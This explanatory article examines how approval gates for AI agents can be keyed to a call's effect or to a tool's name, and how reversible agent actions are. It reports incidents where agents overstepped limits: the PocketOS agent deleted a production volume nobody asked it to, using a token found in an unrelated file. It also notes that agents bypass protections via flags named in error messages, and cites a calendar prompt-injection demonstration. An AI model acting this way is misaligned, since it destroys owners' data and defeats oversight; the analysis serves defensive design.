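# Defining human approval for irreversible AI agent actions by effect rather than by tool name

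## How an AI agent acts and when it asks for approval

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and making calls to other programs. An agent with access to a mail program can send an email itself, whereas a chatbot can only draft one for a person to send. Agents with other kinds of access can edit files, pay bills, change who may open a document or delete records from a database. Models make mistakes, and hostile text in a web page or document can steer them. Most companies that sell agents have therefore made the software pause at certain points until a person allows or refuses the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) treats this approval step as the main place where human judgment enters an agent's work.

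The simplest rule for deciding which steps need approval uses the name of the program the agent wants to run. For example, the agent must stop before using any program that sends mail, but it can run searches without asking. Approval by effect depends instead on what the step would do in the world. An effect is a change or a disclosure, described by what happens, which resource is involved, who receives it and how much is involved. The two rules often give the same answer, but they can give different answers when the same program can do both harmless and ruinous things.

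### From a proposal to a change in the world

A model can only produce text. For that text to change anything, other software, called the harness, has to read it and act on it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. This loop continues until the model returns a message for the user. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

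Bolin uses "agent" and "harness" for the same software, while *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model operating inside a harness, which determines what the model can access and how it may act. The second usage is more helpful for thinking about approval because it separates the model, which proposes an action, from the harness, which carries it out.

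A tool is a program that the harness makes available to the model. Model Context Protocol (2024), an open standard for connecting models to tools, gives every tool a unique name and a description of the inputs it accepts. A tool call is one request to a tool, made up of the tool's name and its arguments, which are the specific inputs for that call. In Bolin's example, the name is `shell` and the arguments are the command `cat README.md` and the folder to run it in. The model wrote the tool call, and the harness ran the command and returned the file's contents.

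An invented case shows what can hang on a call of this kind. A company asks its agent to remove customers who have been inactive for two years. Among the agent's tools is `run_sql`, which passes a query in the database language SQL to the customer database. The model produces this call:

```
tool:   run_sql
query:  DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_active < '2024-12-01'
```

When a reviewer could look at the query, it matches 412 accounts. Invoices don't appear in the call, but the database has a rule, common in such systems, that deleting an account also deletes its invoices.

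Without a gate, the rest takes about a second. The harness finds the program by its name and passes it the query, using whatever access rights the company gave that tool. The database deletes the matching accounts and their invoices. It returns a count of deleted rows, which in common database systems includes the accounts but not the invoices. The harness adds this result to the text, and the model writes a message saying it has removed 412 inactive customers.

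In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live database that a business runs on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the loss to an overly broad configuration that gave the agent write access to production resources during a development task.

### Where the gate sits

The model never accesses the database directly. It only requests a call, so an approval gate can intervene before the call is executed. An approval gate is a rule, in the harness or in the service that the tool reaches, that pauses a call until a person allows or refuses it.

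LangChain, a company whose software many developers use to build agents, documents the sequence for its own gate. After the model generates a response, and before any tool runs, the gate checks each tool call in the response against a policy the developer wrote. If a call matches, the gate saves the state of the work and halts. The reviewer can then approve the call, edit its arguments, or reject it with a reason that goes back to the model. A fourth option, "respond", is for tools whose purpose is to ask the user a question. The harness runs only the calls that the reviewer approved or edited, and the loop resumes.

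A gate of this kind does not depend on the model's good behavior. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, explains that written instructions influence which actions the model attempts, but the harness enforces the permission rules. That enforcement does not extend beyond the harness, however. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex, which limits the files and networks a command can reach, covers Codex's own shell tool. Tools that a user connects from outside must enforce their own guardrails. A company worried about its customer database may therefore want a gate in the database service as well as in the harness.

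Zhou and colleagues describe three common ways for a harness to involve a person. It can ask before every potentially consequential action. It can let the agent act and show a person the results before the work continues. Or it can let the agent run unattended and stop it only at a warning sign, such as sensitive data or an action that nobody can reverse. For the customer deletion, a review afterwards helps only if someone can restore the records. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that permission to call a tool does not determine whether a mistake can be undone.

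Most approval gates have to sort tool calls, because a person cannot carefully read hundreds of requests per task. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual order. Deny rules first block some actions, allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and a person reviews whatever remains. This order is easy to implement, but deciding what the rules should check is harder. The common standard, Model Context Protocol, leaves that decision to developers. It recommends that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not prescribe how to ask for approval.

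### What current products ask people to approve

Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026, along with 59 academic papers and 26 security add-ons. Fifteen of the 21 products pause for approval while the agent works, 16 let people set boundaries, such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write rules in advance. Many products do more than one of these. The survey draws on public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports. One researcher classified most of the material, and a second spot-checked the work. The survey provides good evidence of what companies offer but little about how people use it.

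The products differ in what triggers the question. The last column below applies each kind of trigger to the invented deletion.

| What the gate is keyed to | Products, according to Wang and colleagues | The customer deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's name | LangChain, ChatGPT Actions | Every `run_sql` call prompts, including one that only counts customers |
| The exact command | Claude Code, Manus, Copilot CLI, Cursor, Windsurf | The reviewer sees the query, without the 412 or the invoices |
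| A grant for the session | Copilot CLI's session permissions, Claude Code's "always allow" | If someone allowed `run_sql` an hour ago, nobody gets a question |
| The plan | Devin | The reviewer approves "remove inactive customers" before the query exists |
| The edge of the sandbox | Codex | The prompt appears if the database lies outside the sandbox, whatever the query does |

These categories overlap. LangChain's gate maps tool names to settings, and its documentation uses `execute_sql`, which is similar to `run_sql`, as an example of a tool to gate. But a developer can add a test of the arguments so that only some calls to that tool pause for approval. When Claude Code asks for approval to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the user can choose not to be asked again about any command that begins that way. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves this choice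 as a standing permission for future sessions in the same project.

Products also differ in what they show the reviewer. Wang and colleagues report that, by default, ChatGPT Actions and Manus ask for permission with almost no context, while Claude Code shows the raw command. Some products show more, such as a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after an edit, but Wang and colleagues find that most prompts in practice show only the bare command on a single line. An office manager who wanted the customer list tidied may not be able to read a `DELETE` query, and even a programmer who can read it can't get the number 412 from it.

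A label can describe a tool's effects better than its name does, but it stays the same for every call. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool's developer can label it as read-only or destructive, and the most common use of these labels is to decide whether to show a confirmation prompt, according to the maintainers' post for Model Context Protocol (2026). Codex always requires approval for a connected tool with a destructive label, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides actions into those safe enough to run without asking, those that need a notice, and those that must wait for a person, largely by whether somebody can reverse the action. But it then uses tool labels to assign each action to its tier, with custom rules for exceptions, so the tier depends mostly on the tool rather than on the action's effect.

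A few systems come closer to basing approval on an action's effect. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where agents may edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders without asking. Using the same tool to write anywhere else in the user's home directory always requires approval, since the write could alter the agent's own permissions. Wang and colleagues also describe RTBAS, a research prototype that estimates the risk of each action and asks only about the dangerous ones. In controlled experiments, it prevented all the targeted attacks and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%. The survey found no production system that had adopted it, though Codex approximated the idea and Cursor had a trigger for high-risk actions.

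In April, Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. By November 2026, recent versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions in a mode where a second model reviews actions in the user's place, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Claude Code still prompts the user when a rule explicitly requires it, and it goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. The second model's default block list mostly describes effects, such as mass deletion on cloud storage or irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. It also names specific commands, such as `terraform destroy`, which tears down computing infrastructure.

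Codex sends approval requests to the user by default, but users can have a model review them instead. OpenAI says this review takes into account the action's probable effect, what the user wanted, where the agent is working and what the security rules permit. The model reviews only actions that already need approval, such as those that would leave the sandbox. An action's probable effect therefore influences whether the model approves it, but mostly doesn't determine whether it needs approval.

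### What an approval is for

Should the harness ask a person because the tool's name is `run_sql`, or because 412 accounts and their invoices will be gone?

Basing approval on the tool's name has real advantages. A harness can check a name instantly and without error, and a developer can predict when the prompt will appear. Nobody has to work out in advance what a query will do, whereas basing approval on effect requires a prediction, which can be wrong. The drawback of using names is that a harmless count of customers and the loss of 412 accounts go into the same approval queue, and a person who has approved forty counts may not look closely at the next request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* argues for organizing approval around consequences rather than calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* similarly advises that the approval prompt include what will change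 and how to undo it.

The better answer depends partly on the purpose of approval, which is both to prevent mistakes and to record consent. A person who knows the business may notice that the agent is about to do something nobody wanted. A record of consent lets the company establish later who agreed to what. Codex, for instance, can log each decision on a tool call and whether it came from the user or a configured rule, although this logging is off by default.

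An approval gate is meant to prevent mistakes and to get a person's decision, and it can do one without the other. If a reviewing model stops the customer deletion, it prevents the mistake, but no person has decided anything. If it lets the deletion through, the company has no record of a human decision to lose its invoices, even if the deletion was the right thing to do. In the opposite and more familiar failure, a human reviewer reads the query, recognizes the task and clicks yes without knowing that the invoices will be deleted too. The log then contains a valid approval of the SQL query, but it is hard to call that consent to destroying billing records.

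Anthropic's rules for Claude Code address what an approval covers. When the reviewing model has blocked an action, the user can often lift the block by writing that the action is allowed, but the message must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For example, a force push overwrites the shared history of a piece of software, so telling the agent that it may force-push is not enough unless the user also names the branch that would be overwritten. The rule is stricter for a change to an automated build that would send secrets outside the project when it runs. The user must state that effect, not just approve the edit. By that standard, "yes, run the query" would not authorize the customer deletion, because the human reviewer would have to agree to the loss of the 412 accounts and their invoices.

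## Why a tool's name does not show what a call will do

If approving the customer deletion means agreeing to lose 412 accounts and their invoices, then the harness should ask because of that loss. The argument against name-based gates has three premises:

1. An approval gate should pick out the calls that matter to the person responsible for them.
2. What matters to that person is the effect of the call.
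3. A tool's name does not determine the effect of a call.

If all three hold, a gate that goes by names will miss some dangerous calls and stop some harmless ones.

A tool's name used to be a better guide to what a call would do. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, explain that for sixty years researchers studying computer permissions assumed that trusted code fixes in advance which requests a program can make. A payroll program with permission to send mail sends payslips because its programmers wrote it that way. An agent with the same permission composes its requests as it works. Wei and Xiong summarize the distinction as "Permissions name interfaces; authority describes consequences." A permission for `mail.send`, for example, does not specify which mail the agent may send.

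The second premise is slightly too strong, because an office manager may object to an agent that used a colleague's password even if the result was what everyone wanted. In Wei and Xiong's model, an effect is acceptable only if it falls under a grant somebody gave before the agent started, which leaves room for this objection. But the objection is not a reason to rely on tool names, which don't show whose password a call uses either.

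The conclusion also depends on how often a tool's name fails to show what a call will do. If every tool did one thing, as `get_weather` does, names would work well enough for deciding which calls need approval. Wei and Xiong specify a model and do not measure how deployed systems behave, so support for the third premise has to come from cases.

### Four ways a name and an effect come apart

Some tools are so general that their names show almost nothing about what a call will do. *Tools*, a page of the current Model Context Protocol specification, includes an example tool named `execute_sql`. It takes a region and the text of a query, and the query can be anything the database accepts. A shell tool runs any command, and a web-request tool can fetch a page or place an order. In a browser, `click` can open a menu or transfer money. Coding agents do much of their work through such tools.

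Many tools can also produce the same effect. If the company requires approval for `run_sql`, the agent could still delete the 412 customers by running the database's command-line program in a shell, clicking through the administration website, or writing a short script. It doesn't need to be hostile to do so. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, observes that agents often bypass a protection when doing so looks like the way to reach their goal, and that the error message frequently names the flag that bypasses it. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database software and has a newer version to promote, but anyone can read the error messages.

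The same command can also be harmless on a test copy of a system but destructive on the production one. In July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 was repairing the database of a personal web project when it ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. The command may need a "shadow database", a disposable second database in which Prisma replays the project's past structural changes. Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking for confirmation. The agent mistakenly gave the production database's address as the shadow database address, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*.

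Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the developer had connected the agent directly to the production database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The losses included nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with users, reviews and ratings. The entire tables for blog posts and access keys disappeared because they were missing from the project's outdated record of structural changes. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources. These details rest on one developer's Reddit post, but the mechanism is better supported. Madden confirms that with a single address in the wrong field, planning a change erases a real database.

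A reviewer who sorts commands by name would probably let this one through, because "diff" suggests a comparison. Reading the whole command would help only someone who knew what the shadow-database setting does and recognized the production address. Sometimes the command doesn't even include the address. Madden describes another agent that dropped 87 tables after being asked to change one field, because a settings file pointed to production and the tool had no check for that.

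A tool that only reads can also disclose information. To fetch a web page, a program sends the page's address to a server. If the agent puts a customer's details into that address, whoever runs the server receives them, although nothing has changed on the user's own systems. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol point out that the risk of `search_emails` depends on whether the agent has another tool that can send the emails' contents elsewhere. They cite a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in a calendar event. The attack needed only a tool that read the calendar and another that ran code.

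### The PocketOS deletion

An AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date as April 24, 2026. The two first-hand accounts come from PocketOS's founder and from Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data.

The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found login details that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.

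The agent needed an access token for that, a string of characters that works like a password. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes. Crane says that Railway gave no warning of this and offered no narrower tokens. Railway disputes the second point. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace or a single project, but concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

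The agent then used `curl`, a standard program for sending web requests, to send Railway's API this instruction (the API is the interface through which other programs control Railway):

```
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and as far as Crane could see, its backups were deleted too. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

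Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab says the customer got all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on April 27. Crane's post went up before the recovery and therefore overstates the permanent loss, but the rental businesses had already lost a working weekend.

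The agent's reason for the deletion is less clear. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A model generates such an explanation after the event, and it may not describe what produced the call. Both first-hand accounts give the same call, which is what a gate would have had to catch.

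A gate on a tool for deleting volumes would not have caught the call, because the agent did not use such a tool. A gate on `curl` would have caught it, along with every harmless download. Cursor can show a person the exact command, though Crane describes no such prompt before the deletion. A prompt would have had a fair chance of preventing the deletion, since `volumeDelete` is readable and the task involved no deletions. But the volume's identifier doesn't show that it belongs to production or what happens to the backups, so a reviewer who made the same assumption as the agent could have read the whole command and still approved it.

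The best place for a gate was Railway's own service, because Railway could look up which environment the volume served and what else would be deleted with it, whichever program had sent the request. Crane proposes a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a message to the owner's phone. But other customers' automated scripts use the same API and expect it to act at once, which Abdelwahab describes as the contract they have always relied on. Requiring confirmation for every deletion would break those scripts, so Railway would have to work out which deletions should require it.

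The incident also shows that a call's effect can change while its name stays the same. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume on Railway. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost*, an employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, whereas volumes deleted on Railway's website could be recovered for 48 hours. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour window to the API. The same `volumeDelete` call, with the same arguments, now has a much milder effect than it had in April. A rule written for the old behavior would still match the call, and a rule written in May would still match if Railway reversed the change.

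### What labels on tools can and cannot add

The read-only and destructive labels are two of the Model Context Protocol's four "hints". The table gives the hints' meanings and defaults from *mcp_types*, the documentation of the protocol's official programming library. The last column applies them to the invented `run_sql`.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Accurate value for `run_sql` |
|---|---|---|---|
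| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False | False |
| Destructive | The tool may destroy or overwrite things, and not only add to them | True | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | False |
| Open-world | The tool may interact with outside parties, as a web search does | True | False, if the database is entirely internal |

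The destructive and idempotent hints are meaningful only for tools that are not read-only. If a developer supplies no hints, the harness should assume by default that the tool can destroy things and reach the outside world. The protocol's maintainers report that many developers leave the hints out and that harnesses differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

The specification requires a harness to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server (the program that offers the tools). Whoever writes the tool also writes the hints, so a malicious developer can label a tool as read-only and have it delete files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, raised the problem when the hints were first under discussion, asking how a harness could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The maintainers answer that trust varies, so a company that runs its own servers can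 base rules on their hints, while hints from an unknown server are informational at best. Most harnesses don't draw this distinction and trust any server the user has installed.

Even an accurate hint can't show what a particular call will do, because that depends on the call's arguments. The hint is part of the tool's definition, which the harness receives before the agent makes any calls, so it is the same for every call. The destructive hint covers anything the tool *may* do, so the only accurate label for `run_sql` is destructive, and a harness that follows it will ask for approval whether a query counts rows or deletes them. Accurate destructive hints therefore cause unnecessary approval requests, but they don't let a destructive tool pass as a safe one.

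Disclosure is different, because even an accurate hint can let a dangerous call through. A tool that fetches web pages modifies nothing, so its developer can truthfully label it read-only. The maintainers say that a harness might, for example, skip confirmation for a trusted read-only tool. That harness would also skip confirmation when the agent disclosed customer data by putting it in the address. The harness could also check the open-world hint, but that hint is equally true of an ordinary search for train times.

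The hints also don't show whether anyone can undo the change. Deleting a volume on Railway is still destructive, even though the company has added the 48-hour undo window to its API.

One possible fix is to let a tool's hint vary by call, so that `run_sql` could be labeled read-only for a count and destructive for a deletion. The group that works on tool labels for the Model Context Protocol lists this as an open question. If the group adopts the idea, something will have to examine each query to choose the label, and the hint will then be a prediction of the query's effect.

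### Whether better names would be enough

A name is easy to check even outside the harness. The July version of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires web requests to carry the tool's name in a header, which computers along the way can read without opening the rest of the message. A company can therefore apply rules about names at a checkpoint between its agents and its services. Names also make decisions easy to audit. Two years later, an auditor can confirm from a log that a rule about `run_sql` applied to a call, whereas checking a prediction about 412 accounts would require knowing what was in the database that day.

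In the specification's own `execute_sql` example, the developer has chosen to copy the region into a header too. A checkpoint that reads only the headers can identify that a query will run in `us-west1`, but not whether it will delete anything. Tool names may also be ambiguous, because the protocol says only that they should be unique within one server. Two servers can each offer a tool named `search`, and a rule for one may match the other.

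Requiring approval for every call to a tool works well when calls are rare and each one is serious. A company that pays by bank transfer twice a month can require approval for every call to `send_transfer` with little inconvenience. The same rule is unworkable for a shell that an agent uses hundreds of times a day.

The company could replace `run_sql` with two narrower tools, `count_customers` and `delete_customer`, and require human approval only for the second. This would be an improvement, because each tool's name would then show what kind of effect a call will have. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, GitHub does something similar for its automated agent workflows. The server that supplies the tools is read-only, a separate job with its own permissions carries out any writes, and an allow list determines which tools an agent can see.

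Narrow, predefined tools work when developers know in advance which operations an agent will need. But the name `delete_customer` doesn't show which customer will be deleted, how many calls will follow, or whether the invoices will be deleted too. Similarly, `send_email` doesn't show who will receive the message or what it contains. Narrow tools also offer no protection if the agent has a shell and a password. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own set of predefined tools and claims that they make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That may be nearly right for unplanned operations if the agent has no other access to Railway. But the PocketOS agent had `curl` and a token, and adding narrow tools would have removed neither. Railway's more useful precaution is letting agents connect to those tools without leaving any token on the user's computer.

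A harness can also check a call's arguments against a deny list and stop any call that matches a known danger. Prisma has built this kind of check into its own software, which since version 6.15 has refused to run the most destructive commands for an agent until a person explicitly consents. On July 17, 2026, eleven days before the web project lost its tables, Prisma (2026) extended the check to `prisma db push` when the command includes the flag that accepts data loss. Lists like this grow as people discover new ways to lose data, so they work best against mistakes somebody has already made. Madden writes that the refusals and earlier fixes were not enough.

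Prisma's newest version offers another rule, which blocks any SQL `DELETE` without a `WHERE` clause. `WHERE` limits a deletion to certain rows, so the rule catches an agent that is about to empty a table by accident. It is easy to apply and almost never wrong when it blocks a call. But the invented customer deletion would still pass because it has a `WHERE` clause, even though that clause matches 412 accounts. A rule that checked only for the word `WHERE` would also allow `WHERE 1 = 1`, which matches every row.

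Patterns work better when they identify the resource as well as the command. A rule that required approval for any command containing the production database's address would have stopped the July deletion, whatever Prisma's command was called. Such a rule is partly based on effect, because it depends on which resource the command touches. It fails when the address is in a settings file instead of the command, or when the command is one such as `npm test`, which runs whatever the project's script contains.

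The most thorough defense is to stop the agent from making free-form calls and have it choose from a fixed list of actions. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), two researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, propose a "finite action calculus" in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. It consists of a finite set of action types, a type for each parameter (an amount has to be a number, for example), a set of policy conditions, and a function that allows or denies every proposed action. The model proposes an action from the list, and an ordinary program with no language model in it checks the action, its parameters and the context, such as who the user is. If the program allows the action, a trusted adapter, rather than the model, writes the real tool call.

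Bhattarai and Vu state that, under this design, no output from the model can cause an action that is off the list or that the check denies, provided that the check is correct, always gives the same answer to the same input, and covers every call. This guarantee follows almost directly from the assumptions, but it is still valuable because it holds even when hostile text has taken complete control of the model. The check doesn't read the document containing that text, so the text can't alter it.

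The guarantee covers only forbidden actions, and a permitted action can still be harmful. Bhattarai and Vu point out that a user who may send email can still send harmful email. Similarly, if `delete_volume` is on the list and the policy allows it for this user, the design will let the agent delete the production volume as well as the test one, unless someone has written a condition that distinguishes them. To write that condition, the developer has to know what each volume is for. The check then uses the call's parameters and context, rather than the tool's name, to work out what the call would affect, so a fixed list succeeds to the extent that its policy describes effects.

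Such lists suit agents with a settled job, such as one that answers customers and issues refunds up to a fixed amount. They work poorly for coding agents, because much of a coding agent's value comes from running commands that nobody listed in advance. Adding an action like `execute_sql`, which takes free text as its parameter, would bring back the original problem, because the action's name would not show what a call will do.

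Prisma's newest version applies part of the same idea to database changes. It has no command for deleting a whole database and needs no shadow database, so the July mistake has no equivalent there. When a change would destroy data, the software lists the affected tables and columns, and approval covers only those. But an agent with the password to the production database can bypass Prisma by connecting directly, and Madden acknowledges that no tool can physically stop it.

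## What makes an action irreversible

If no tool can physically stop an agent that has the password, it matters whether somebody can put things back afterwards. It is tempting to call an action reversible whenever an undo command exists for it, but Waghmare and Sufi set a stricter test. They count an action as exactly restorable only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Somebody recorded the prior state in full, in a version history or a copy that predates the call.
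2. The acting party can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

Each condition can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the company with the 412 inactive customers kept no backup. The agent has full write access and no customer has noticed the deletion, but the names and invoice amounts no longer exist anywhere. The log may contain the query and the number of deleted rows, but these can't restore the records. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system for running several agents on shared data. Before each write, the system copies whatever an undo will need, because the command that deletes a database doesn't contain the data needed to rebuild it.

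If a complete backup exists but only the hosting company can restore it, the data are safe, but the agent's owner can't recover them alone. PocketOS was in roughly this position while it waited for Railway.

An example of the condition about outsiders is an agent that makes the customer list public by mistake and changes the setting back an hour later. The agent knew the old setting and had the right to restore it, but anyone who downloaded the list still has a copy. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness with a built-in undo, notes that undoing restores the agent's own state "but cannot recall what the world already saw".

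This last condition is hard to apply strictly. If an agent moves a meeting and then moves it back, the guests may get two notifications, so outsiders have seen the change. Waghmare and Sufi ignore such incidental notifications and ask only whether someone can restore the meeting. If the purpose of a call is to deliver content to outsiders, they count it as irreversible even when the sender can delete the message. They acknowledge that the line between incidental notifications and purposeful delivery needs clearer guidance.

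### Compensation and what it leaves behind

When nobody can restore the earlier state, a further action may still make the outcome acceptable. For example, a refund doesn't erase a payment, but it gives the customer the money back. Database researchers developed this idea long before anyone built AI agents.

A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes completely or not at all. While one is running, the database usually locks the records involved, so a transaction that lasts for hours holds up everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job into short transactions, $T_1$ to $T_n$, and writing a compensating transaction $C_i$ for each step that might need undoing. They called the whole job a saga. The database guarantees that it will run one of two sequences:

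$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_2, C_1$$

Either the job finishes, or the database compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. In the paper's airline example, if step $T_i$ reserves a seat, the compensating step $C_i$ subtracts one from the number of reservations. It can't write back the old number, because other people may have booked or canceled in the meantime.

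Even a correct compensation can leave something behind. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, work through a flight with 100 seats:

| Step | Seats reserved | Requests turned away so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 10 |
| One customer books 5 seats | 100 | 10 |
| Another customer asks for 3 seats | 100 | 11 |
| The first customer cancels | 95 | 11 |
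| The same day without the first customer | 98 | 10 |

The cancellation worked as intended, but the second customer still has no seats. Korth and colleagues call a compensation "sound" if it leaves everything as it would have been if the other people had acted alone. This is easy when everyone only adds to or subtracts from a number, because the order doesn't matter. The cancellation isn't sound here because the airline made a decision based on the temporary number.

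A refund may also fail to undo everything a sale caused. Korth and colleagues point out that the sale may have led the shop to order more stock and add the customer to a mailing list. Returning the money changes neither, unless someone wrote the compensating transaction to handle them. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software engineers, warns that compensation is specific to each application and may not restore the data to its original state.

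Garcia-Molina and Salem thought that even a letter could be compensated for by sending a second letter explaining the problem, and a check by having the bank stop the payment. They gave no way to compensate for firing a missile.

Recent papers disagree about whether a sent email is recoverable. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, class it as compensable because the agent can send a correction, while *CoAgent* treats external mail as unrecoverable. Either can be right, depending on the email's effect. If the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, a correction easily fixes the problem. If it contained another customer's invoice, the recipient still has the invoice after an apology. The papers disagree because they classify `send_email` rather than the effect of a particular email.

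Whether an action is compensable also depends on who must find the result acceptable. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, that is the principal, the party on whose authority the agent acts, and the cost must have a known limit. The customer who lost three seats is not the principal and has no say. A company that calls its agent's bookings compensable because it can cancel them has considered only the effect on itself.

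An action is irreversible when those acting can neither restore the earlier state nor compensate for the change, using the means and authority they have.

### The same action in different situations

A researcher in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, would not ask whether deleting is reversible in general. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, build on a definition that is always relative to a set of states $S$ and a set of available actions. An action $a$ is reversible if, for every state $s$ in $S$ where it can run, some sequence $\pi$ of the available actions leads back:

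$$\pi[a[s]] = s$$

The steps needed to undo an action may depend on the state in which it ran. For one fixed undo to work in every state, the action must be restricted to running when everything that it and its undo change already has a known value. For example, if a hypothetical command, `make_private`, runs only on public documents, `make_public` always undoes it. But if it also runs on documents shared with five colleagues, no fixed command can undo it, because the call doesn't include the list of colleagues.

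Which actions are available depends on who is acting. An administrator's agent may be able to restore a backup that a sales clerk's agent can't open. The starting state also matters, and for a deletion the important part is often the backup. Restoring last night's copy of the customer database brings back the accounts as they were then, without this morning's address changes.

A reversible action can also become irreversible over time. If an agent deletes a Railway volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and the owner notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the 48-hour undo window has closed. If the agent had deleted it on a Tuesday, the owner would probably have noticed in time to restore it. What other people do in the meantime also matters, and experiments have studied this.

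### Undo commands put to the test

Waghmare and Sufi tested claims that actions in the version control system Git and the database SQLite can be undone. They ran six unmodified tools through 16 scenarios, with two sample texts per scenario, for a total of 32 observations. Repeating the full test produced the same results.

In Git, a commit saves a snapshot of the project. The documented way to undo one is a soft reset, which moves the project's history back by one commit and leaves the files alone. For an ordinary commit, this restored everything that Waghmare and Sufi measured. When the commit completed a merge, which joins two lines of work, the reset restored the files but not Git's markers of an unfinished merge, with both sample texts. Without those markers, Git records the next commit as an ordinary one, and the history no longer shows the merge.

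The same reset was worse when a colleague had committed after the agent, because it removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk, however.

In SQLite, the agent created a table, and the undo dropped it. That worked for a plain table. If the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite also created an internal table for the counter, which remained, empty, after the drop. Few people would mind that, but if somebody had added a row to the new table before the undo, dropping the table deleted that row too. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that only compared the states before and after would have passed. When Waghmare and Sufi added a check for work done after the agent's action, it blocked the undo and saved the row.

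An undo command can also have no effect. In SQLite, `ROLLBACK` can cancel a change only before it is committed, and the tool for writing data had already committed its change by the time it returned. The old values could be restored only from a copy.

For the browser tests, Waghmare and Sufi typed two drafts into a local web form, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. They varied how the page stored the draft. They tested 46 cases each in Chromium and Firefox and 20 in Safari. They ran each case twice and got the same outcome both times. The table shows what came back when they reopened the tab.

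| How the page stored the draft | Chromium 158 | Firefox 160 | Safari 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Full draft | Full draft | Nothing |
| Plain text box, saved in the tab's temporary storage | Full draft | Full draft | Nothing |
| Plain text box, saved in the browser at every edit | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Plain text box, saved in the browser after the first edit only | Full draft | Full draft | First edit only |
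| Editor with formatting, not saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Opening the page's address again, instead of reopening the closed tab, lost the unsaved drafts in all three browsers. Whether closing a tab is reversible therefore depends on how the page is reopened, even within one browser. The results don't show that Safari's design is to blame, because the browsers ran under different settings and Waghmare and Sufi operated Safari through its ordinary menus instead of an automation program.

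These cases were all chosen to test particular claims, so the counts don't show how often undo fails in practice. But one consistent failure is enough to refute a claim that an undo always works. A developer who had marked Git commits as restorable would need to add "unless a merge is in progress".

### Irreversible and serious are different questions

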